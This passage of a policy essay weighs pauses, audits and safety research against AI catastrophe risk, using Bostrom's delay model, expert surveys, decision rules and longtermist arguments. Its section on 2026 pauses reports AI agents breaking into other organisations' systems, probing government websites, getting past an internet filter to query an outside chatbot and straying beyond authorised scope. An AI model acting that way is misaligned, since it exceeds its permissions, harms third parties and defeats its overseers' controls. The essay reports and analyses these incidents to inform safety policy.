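which holds for any risk below 97%. If life expectancy rises only to 60, the cut-off is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

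The 97% cut-off would fall only to 77% if a successful superintelligence had just a 10% chance of bringing such long lives and otherwise changed nothing. Discounting has a much larger effect: at the 3% rate Bostrom uses in later versions of the model, the cut-off for a life expectancy of 1,400 years falls to 44%.

Few people who support a pause want to give up superintelligence for ever, so Bostrom's model of delay is more relevant to them. The risk falls by a constant share each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

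p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk declines. The starting risk isn't in the formula, so it affects how long to wait but not how safe the system should be at launch. The table follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
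|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its size | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If research makes very little difference, waiting achieves little, and if it lowers the risk very fast, a short wait is enough.

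The best length of delay depends just as much on the size of the benefit. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, but it rises to nearly 11 years if superintelligence would raise life expectancy only to 60. A 3% discount rate lengthens the eight-month delay to about two and a half years, though a better quality of life after the launch would shorten it again.

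Belief in superintelligence is therefore not enough reason to slow or pause development. It makes an AI takeover easier to imagine, but it also increases what people would lose by waiting. By Bostrom's measure, a sceptic who expects AI to do little for human lifespans loses almost nothing by waiting, although she may also see less danger in going ahead.

Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a nearly ready system, because they can test it and use it to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years at that stage, and in some it is best to speed up beforehand. He assumes these rates of progress, which nobody has measured.

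He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Governments might never lift the pause, or might build an oppressive system to enforce it. He thinks many of these risks are smaller when a single leading developer slows down to take precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up.

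### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was appalled by the paper. His objections include that it ignores future generations, whom he cares about, and that most people would never accept a large chance of everyone dying soon in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks telling them they had misunderstood their own preferences would be a bad kind of paternalism. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

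Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", since politicians may take the conclusions literally anyway. That is a fair worry about how people will use the paper, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

The objection about preferences is stronger. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics. That rate still implies that people would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and it is hard to believe that many would.

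The model also overstates how many people would die during a short pause, because it assumes a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, chosen to give people an average of 40 years left. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Most people are young enough to survive a delay of a few years. When the risk is 20%, another year's wait in Bostrom's version has to lower it by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, but with the actual death rate, about half a point is enough. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, a wait of several years would then be justified, instead of eight months.

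Superintelligence may not be the only route to longer lives. Work on specialised medical AI could continue during a pause in training general-purpose frontier models. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would greatly change how long it makes sense to wait. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. But he treats such treatments as a variation on the model and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

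Bostrom's simple comparison also assumes that everyone alive would share the benefit. If only a tenth of people received the treatments and nobody else's life changed, the average would be 176 years and the cut-off 77%. That average doesn't show that the other nine-tenths would risk their lives for no benefit.

### Relying on later checkpoints

Another argument against restraint now is that there will be better opportunities for it later. Developers test models before releasing them, and companies and governments can stop at any stage if a test reveals something alarming. They will also know more by then, which is a reason not to give up benefits today.

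Bostrom's work gives this some support. He models a series of safety tests and finds that deciding whether to launch or wait based on the results does better than any fixed launch date. But his tests are crude, because a system's chance of failing one equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe therefore passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

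More checkpoints help only if they fail for different reasons. If four independent checkpoints each caught 70% of dangerous models, fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous models would get past all of them. If all four relied on the same flawed test, 30 in 100 would.

The checkpoint also has to come before the harm, and a model that is good at hacking can be dangerous as soon as it exists. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

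Finally, someone has to be willing to pause development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its policy of pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a policy is weakest when competition is closest. By contrast, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI decided in September 2026 to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

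The checkpoints argument therefore gives people who think current models are unlikely to cause irreversible harm a good reason to oppose a long pause today. Later checkpoints still need preparation, so the argument does not justify doing nothing. Auditors must have access to the models, governments must know who is training what, and rival countries need a way to check that the others have stopped. Incident reports and audits would provide some of this long before anyone had to decide on a pause.

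### Why developers paused in 2026

Developers' actual restraint has had little to do with models like these. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until 28 August. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face breach, but also partly in response to a forecast. It had said earlier that month that it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the company's "Critical" level.

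OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something that had already happened. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

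Anthropic acted for similar reasons after its own models' break-ins. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

None of these pauses requires a belief in superintelligence. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers has good reason to stop running them until it can contain them, just as an airline grounds a plane with a faulty engine. The pause works without anyone else's cooperation, since agents that aren't running can't break into anything. It can be short, because engineers have a specific fault to fix. But such a fault is a reason to stop the activity that went wrong, and doesn't show that every developer should stop training.

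Calls for broader restraint rely more on forecasts. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

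Some evidence supports Amodei's premise. Anthropic reported a few days later that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figures suggest that research is becoming more automated, but it is still only a prediction that this will make AI too fast to control. Amodei's first step is closer to an audit than to a pause, so it is much easier to justify while that prediction remains uncertain.

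The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, relies almost entirely on forecasts. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no observed failure can show directly what one would do. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Its stated concerns ranged from people losing their economic role and freedom to human extinction. A sceptic who thinks such a system is impossible might expect the ban to do little harm, unless governments enforced it by restricting ordinary models as well.

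The open letter of March 2023 had a clearer plan for using the time. In the passage Gans quotes, it asked developers to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. That is at least one way a delay might lower the risk, although the letter did not estimate by how much.

Restraint based on these forecasts also depends on other developers in a way that OpenAI's pauses didn't. If one company stops out of fear that someone will build an uncontrollable system, its rivals can still build one, and Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A company that paused alone might still use its lead to make its own models safer, but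 its pause would give the world very little extra time.

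## Acting on small or disputed probabilities

A forecast of disaster can justify a pause only if the disaster is likely enough, and the case for research funding also depends on how likely it is. Nobody can calculate that probability from past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. The published figures are opinions, and individual answers range from 0% to 100%.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

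The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

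AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The answers date from December 2024, well before OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, of whom about 10% replied, and analysed 1,580 responses.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people who have been unusually good at predicting near-term events. Its 2022 tournament included a question about extinction from AI by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the institute's current panel answered a question about much smaller disasters.

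*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. One of these risks was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI that can deceive people, hack or design weapons well enough to cause mass harm.

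| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same | 0.38% (median) |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% (median) |
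| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | The same | 70% (median) |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The high and low figures conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes. On the question about more than 50 deaths, a toll that a single airliner crash can exceed, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts. But in the 2022 tournament they had put the chance of extinction at about an eighth of the experts' figure. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about the most extreme outcome.

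The rise in AI researchers' median answer from 5% to 10% also makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 51% of respondents across all versions of the question gave at least 10%, so slightly fewer such answers would have lowered the median.

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. But the study's definition of a catastrophe covers events of very different sizes. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to a $10 trillion loss, 100 times the financial threshold. An expert imagining a pandemic and one imagining a market crash could have given the same answer. The experts also rated only risks in their own field, and people may choose to study a risk because it already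 worries them.

The panel also estimated that "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, to 12%. That reduction would be worth $1 trillion if each catastrophe killed a million people, but only $10 billion if each did $100 billion of damage. It can't be attributed to audits or research specifically, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions unspecified.

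### How wording and respondents change the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median answer in 2023 was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. The two answers can't both be right, because the general version includes every disaster that the narrower one does. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

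The format of the answer may matter far more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an experiment in which people first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered as "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that this result has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects on society give figures similar to or higher than those of other researchers. So the typical researcher who writes 5% probably doesn't mean one in a million. The experiment still gives good reason to distrust quick answers from people who have never considered the question.

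"Disempowerment" could mean that people lose control of their future without dying, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. A cost-benefit test that multiplies probability by deaths therefore can't use the median of 10% directly.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its question. When another survey instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud.

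Critics also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to respond to the survey. AI Impacts checked by looking only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer in 2023 was also 5%, so safety campaigners are unlikely to have produced the result, though nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond would have said.

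Individuals' estimates are a much poorer guide. Journalists quote these people because their views are striking. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

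Asking AI systems doesn't help either. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. The median answer was 10%, and the answers varied far less than human researchers' do. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers probably reflected human estimates.

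Some of the disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. Grace breaks the classic argument into three steps: superhuman systems would pursue goals, those goals would be very bad for people, and the systems would be able to impose them. She doubts the first step partly because customers may prefer a system that does its job in familiar ways to one that looks for any possible route to its objective. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 12.5% overall. Someone who gives each step 10% gets 0.1%, which is 125 times lower even though the two estimates differ by a factor of only five on each step.

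### Whether the figures are too unreliable for policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base decisions on estimates of AI existential risk. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and craters. Forecasters have no past cases or well-tested theory for extinction caused by AI, so they have only their judgement.

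A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that her estimates of small probabilities are accurate. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 100 disasters whose true chance is 1 in 10,000. Her estimates are a hundred times too high, but there is a 99% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case her record looks excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one.

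Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She thinks scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of extinction are not. Nobody can usefully test the prediction of extinction itself, but researchers can test some of the steps towards it, such as whether models evade their developers' controls.

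The usual reply is that people who choose to do nothing are also assuming a probability. AI Impacts calls policy decisions bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states the guess. For example, a government might reject a $10 billion AI safety programme because it thinks the programme isn't worth the money. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, it would be betting that the programme would cut the chance of catastrophe by less than 1 in 65,000 over the decade.

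This reply shows that governments can't avoid judging likelihood, but it doesn't show that a survey median is a good estimate. How much the accuracy of the estimate matters depends on the policy. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the research programme would have to remove about 3% of the decade's risk to be worth its cost. If the experts' 3% is spread the same way, the programme would have to remove about 0.4%. A reader who is unsure which group is right can still support the programme if she thinks research is at least modestly effective.

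The case for a pause depends much more on whose estimate is used. To be worthwhile, the one-year pause that permanently set back AI-driven growth by a year would have to cut the risk of everyone in the country dying by about 0.14 percentage points. That is more than a third of the extinction risk from AI that the superforecasters estimated before 2100, but only about a twentieth of what the experts estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against research or audits.

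### Pascal's mugging

Some people reject AI safety because it seems to depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. Philosophers call the extreme case *Pascal's mugging*, a name that Yudkowsky coined in 2007. A stranger demands $1,000 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill 10²⁰ people, a hundred billion billion. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The expected harm of refusing is then

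10⁻¹⁵ × 10²⁰ = 100,000 deaths

so anyone who simply minimises expected deaths should pay. If you decide that the chance is a thousand times smaller, he can add three zeros to his threat.

The same reasoning can override much more important choices. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving 10²⁰. The second option saves 100 million people in expectation, although it will almost certainly save nobody. *Fanaticism* is the view that for any certain good, however great, and any probability, however small, there is some prize large enough to make the gamble better.

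A 1% risk of death is very different from this. It is about 85 times as large as an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads, which is about 1 in 8,500, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt. The argument for reducing a 1% risk also doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, because each person has a strong reason to avoid a 1% chance of dying, whatever happens to everyone else.

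Counting only people alive now also stops the mugger from raising the stakes without limit, because he can threaten at most about 8.3 billion deaths. If the chance that he'll carry out the threat is one in a quadrillion and each life is valued at $10 million, preventing those deaths is worth about $83, so it isn't worth paying him $1,000.

The objection becomes more serious when the measure barely changes the probability. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is one in a million over the decade and the $10 billion programme would remove a tenth of it. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, that reduction is worth about $65 million, less than a hundredth of the cost. Justifying the programme on these grounds would take stakes more than 150 times larger, which usually means counting people who haven't been born. At one in a billion or less, the argument starts to resemble the mugging. In Jones's model,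 spending stops being justified at a much higher risk, about 2.4% in consistent units.

If the programme cut the risk by 1 in 65,000, a donor who gave $10,000 towards it would be responsible for a cut of about 1 in 65 billion. She wouldn't be fanatical for making a small contribution to a large effort, just as people aren't fanatical for voting even though one vote almost never decides an election.

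### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to deal with the mugger is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and Buffon observed that men of that age don't worry about dying that day. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a similar rule but put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

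Neither threshold justifies ignoring the estimates in the surveys, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold. Monton's is so low that someone using it couldn't dismiss even the mugger's threat, which had a one in a quadrillion chance of being real. Someone using Buffon's could, but whether a risk falls below his threshold depends on how the risk is described. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 3.7 million on any given day. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would always ignore the risk, although the total is 100 times the threshold.

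The result also depends on which probability the threshold applies to. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% and a programme cuts it by 1 in 65,000, the risk is large enough to count under Buffon's rule, but the reduction is not. And if 20,000 laboratories each run a 1 in 20,000 risk of starting an epidemic, each may ignore its own risk under the rule, even though together they will start one epidemic on average.

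The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that avoiding fanaticism has a drawback even without a fixed threshold. Suppose a measure will certainly save a million people, and someone offers to double the number saved in exchange for lowering the chance of success by 1% of its current value. Accepting seems a clear improvement, and so does accepting the next such offer. After 1,000 of them, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who wants to avoid that outcome must either refuse an offer that looks just as good as the ones before it or say that each step is an improvement but the last option isn't better than the first. The second view makes it hard to choose consistently.

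Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the puzzle. However, it does little to support scepticism about AI safety, because it arises only when the stakes can keep growing, and the number of people alive now is a natural limit on them.

### Maximin

Other rules do not use precise probabilities. Under *maximin*, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This seems to favour AI safety, since human extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be.

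But maximin, applied strictly, supports none of the three measures. An audit might miss a dangerous model, so the worst outcome with audits is still a catastrophe, and society has paid for the audits as well. The same is true of safety research. A temporary pause may also end in catastrophe if a rival keeps working or the pause ends before anyone has solved the problem. Maximin would not favor even a measure that cut the risk from 10% to 0.1%, because the worst outcome would still be possible.

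Maximin doesn't clearly support a permanent ban, even one that made the catastrophe impossible. A government might have to go to war to enforce the ban, or the world might face a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. Either outcome could also be catastrophic.

The economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin in 1975 with the example of someone choosing between a dull job at home and a much better one in another city. Taking the better job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires her to take the dull job however safe the flight is. Few people make decisions this way, so supporters of maximin need to explain when it applies.

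### Sunstein's precautionary principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle, under which people must not do anything potentially dangerous until someone proves it safe. He argued that such a principle forbids every option, including inaction. For example, nobody can prove that training a more capable model is safe, because it might lead to a catastrophe. But nobody can prove that pausing is safe either, because it might delay a cure for a deadly disease or give the lead to a less careful developer.

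His alternative is a *catastrophic harm precautionary principle*. Regulators should give close attention to the expected harm of catastrophes, even unlikely ones, and may pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. When regulators can't assign probabilities, it can make sense to eliminate the worst outcome. But they must first consider what that would cost, what new dangers it would create, and how much worse that outcome is than the worst outcomes of the alternatives.

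This principle supports incident reports and audits, which cost little, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, and help governments decide whether to do more. It also supports safety research, although a funding body would have to check that the work didn't mainly make dangerous models more capable.

A pause is harder to judge. Losing a year's growth would be expensive, but much less bad than extinction. If lost growth were the only danger, a pause that reliably prevented extinction would be worthwhile. But a pause in one country might just let developers elsewhere catch up, and that country would then have given up growth for very little protection. Sunstein's principle favours a pause only if there is good reason to think that other countries would join or that developers would use the time well.

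### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when maximin is reasonable. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, published in 2006, he adapted three conditions from John Rawls:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.

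He added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes the mugger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument helps show that the first condition is met. If nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, there is more reason to consider maximin, although people usually use the argument to object to drastic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a loss of control to superintelligence isn't a realistic threat. That reply would be weaker for an engineered pandemic or a major cyberattack, since people already know how these could happen.

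The second condition, that people care little about the gains they would give up, is easier to meet for some measures than for others. Developers and taxpayers would give up little for audits or research, but a long pause might require giving up much more. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about those gains, but a patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might help to discover cares a great deal.

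However, none of the three measures guarantees an acceptable minimum, so maximin alone can't justify any of them under Gardiner's conditions. Those conditions better fit a narrower kind of restraint. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release the weights of a model that could help a trained team make a pandemic virus. Keeping the weights private would reliably stop that model from spreading, and the developer could still offer most of its benefits through a service with safeguards. This wouldn't eliminate the danger, because someone else might release a similar model later.

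Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic also calls for a rough judgment of probability. A regulator doesn't need to know whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 3%, but does need some reason to think it is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a quadrillion. The same requirement has to apply to the dangers of taking precautions, because otherwise someone could oppose any precaution by imagining a disaster that it might cause.

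## Deciding how much future people count

Most of the calculations so far count only people alive today. If humanity died out, the people who might have been born later would never exist. Some philosophers think this would be by far the worst thing about extinction, while others think it would harm nobody. Two people who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can therefore disagree by a factor of thousands about the expected harm.

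### The same risk under four views

Suppose a measure lowers the chance that humanity dies out this year by one in a million. About 8.3 billion people are alive now. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) includes a scenario for future births in which humanity stays on Earth, 10 billion people live in each century, and the species lasts another million years, which is within the normal range for mammals. That means about 100 million births a year and 100 trillion future people.

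| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8.3 billion | 8,300 |
| People alive now and everyone born in the next 30 years | 8.3 + 3 = 11.3 billion | 11,300 |
| Everyone, with future lives discounted at 3% a year | 8.3 + 3.3 = 11.6 billion | 11,600 |
| Everyone, undiscounted | About 100 trillion | 100 million |

At 3%, a harm 100 years away counts about one nineteenth as much as the same harm now, because 1.03¹⁰⁰ is about 19.2. Adding up all future births gives

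100 million × (1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + …) ≈ 100 million / 0.03 ≈ 3.3 billion

so a million years of births count for no more than 33 years of births would without discounting.

Someone who counts only people alive now will therefore agree about most measures with someone who discounts at 3%. Both differ much more from someone who counts distant lives in full, because that makes the expected harm about 12,000 times as large.

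If lives are discounted at 3% a year, one death today outweighs two million deaths in 500 years. A government could then justify burying waste that was certain to kill two million people in 2526 if doing so saved one person now, which few people would accept. The usual reasons for discounting, investment returns and impatience, don't support this conclusion, because neither makes someone born later matter less.

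A better reason to discount is that future people may never exist. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year for this possibility, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. At that rate, all future births count as about 100 billion lives, and the measure saves about 108,000 people in expectation. That is 13 times the figure for people alive now, but far below 100 million.

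### The longtermist argument

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. If the settlement would last a billion years, delaying it by ten million years loses 1% of its value, as does a rise of one percentage point in the chance that humanity dies out first. At a 3% annual discount rate, avoiding that extra percentage point of risk justifies a delay of only about four months.

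Greaves and MacAskill defend a more general thesis, *strong longtermism*. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are also close to the best for the far future, and most of their benefits come more than about a century from now. They compare efforts to protect the far future with mosquito nets, one of the cheapest known ways to save lives. In the earlier comparison, a $1 billion AI measure had to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 40,000 to do as well as charities that save lives this cheaply. If 100 trillion future people count too, a cut of 1 in 500 million is enough.

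In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, with AI as the largest source of risk.

The argument has five premises:

1. People matter equally whenever they live.
2. It is better if more people exist, provided their lives are good.
3. The future could contain an enormous number of people.
4. People today can change the chance that this future happens.
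5. A small change in that chance matters in proportion to the size of what is at stake.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that their thesis survives several changes to the second premise, but they acknowledge that it may depend on how people should treat very small probabilities, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

### Whether failing to create people harms anyone

The second premise is false on the person-affecting view that Bostrom used in his work on timing. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills the people who are alive, and someone who is never born doesn't miss anything.

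The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. On a person-affecting view, the second war is only slightly worse, because it kills another 83 million people. If the survivors of the first war would have had 100 trillion descendants, someone who counts those lives in full will think the second war is about 12,000 times worse.

Surveys don't settle which reaction is right. In one that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. This could mean that people usually forget about the future, or just that their answers are easy to influence.

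Bostrom considered what a person-affecting view implies if nobody alive now would live to see humanity settle space. Sudden extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each person. He placed this loss in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be "very important" but would not override everything else.

According to Southan's (2022) *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Greaves and MacAskill reply that strong longtermism can also rest on improving the lives of people who will exist in any case, which doesn't rely on the value of creating people. An example would be preventing a permanent dictatorship that used AI to control its citizens. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that reducing existential risk shouldn't be longtermists' only priority, since people can influence the long-term future in many other ways.

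This reply runs into the *non-identity problem*. A dictatorship would change whom people met and when they had children, so after a few generations it would rule over people who wouldn't have existed without it. If a woman born in 2200 under the dictatorship has a life worth living, it hasn't made her worse off. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses this problem to argue that even if an action would be best for the far future, people may not be obliged to take it.

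A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the founders of the dictatorship harmed nobody born long afterwards, which is hard to believe. But someone can reject that conclusion without accepting the second premise. She might care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, and still see no loss if there are fewer of them. She would have a strong reason to prevent a lasting AI dictatorship, but she would want to prevent extinction mainly because of the people it would kill.

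### Whether later risks cancel the gain

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that creating good lives has value, but disputes the arithmetic used to value reductions in extinction risk. In 2013 Bostrom multiplied a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point by the 10¹⁶ people who could live on Earth over a billion years, and concluded that it would be worth at least 100 million lives. But people today can't protect humanity for a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about 2 in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk about 100,000 times higher.

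Thorstad's argument in *High risk, low reward* is easiest to see in its simplest model. Each century of human life has value v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

v × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …) = v / r

Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through the century by f × r, so its value is

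f × r × v / r = f × v

When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future that the action protects is shorter, and these two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life.

In the earlier example, the measure cut the risk by one in a million and each century contained 10 billion lives. If the risk in every century is 20%, getting through this one is worth 10 billion / 0.2 = 50 billion lives. The measure then saves 50,000 people in expectation, instead of 100 million. That is only six times as many as if we count just the people alive now. If the risk is 1% a century, the measure saves a million people in expectation.

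There may also be far fewer future people than longtermists assume. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, and well below two in many countries. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66 and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The measure would then save fewer than 40,000 people in expectation, even if humanity faced no other risks. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) conclude that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. According to Thorstad, one reason is that wars and famines could also greatly reduce the number of future people.

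The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. If risk stays at 20% a century for only two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of human life, but it is worth only a tenth of a century if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries. Thorstad gives the analogy of a woman with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time she has.

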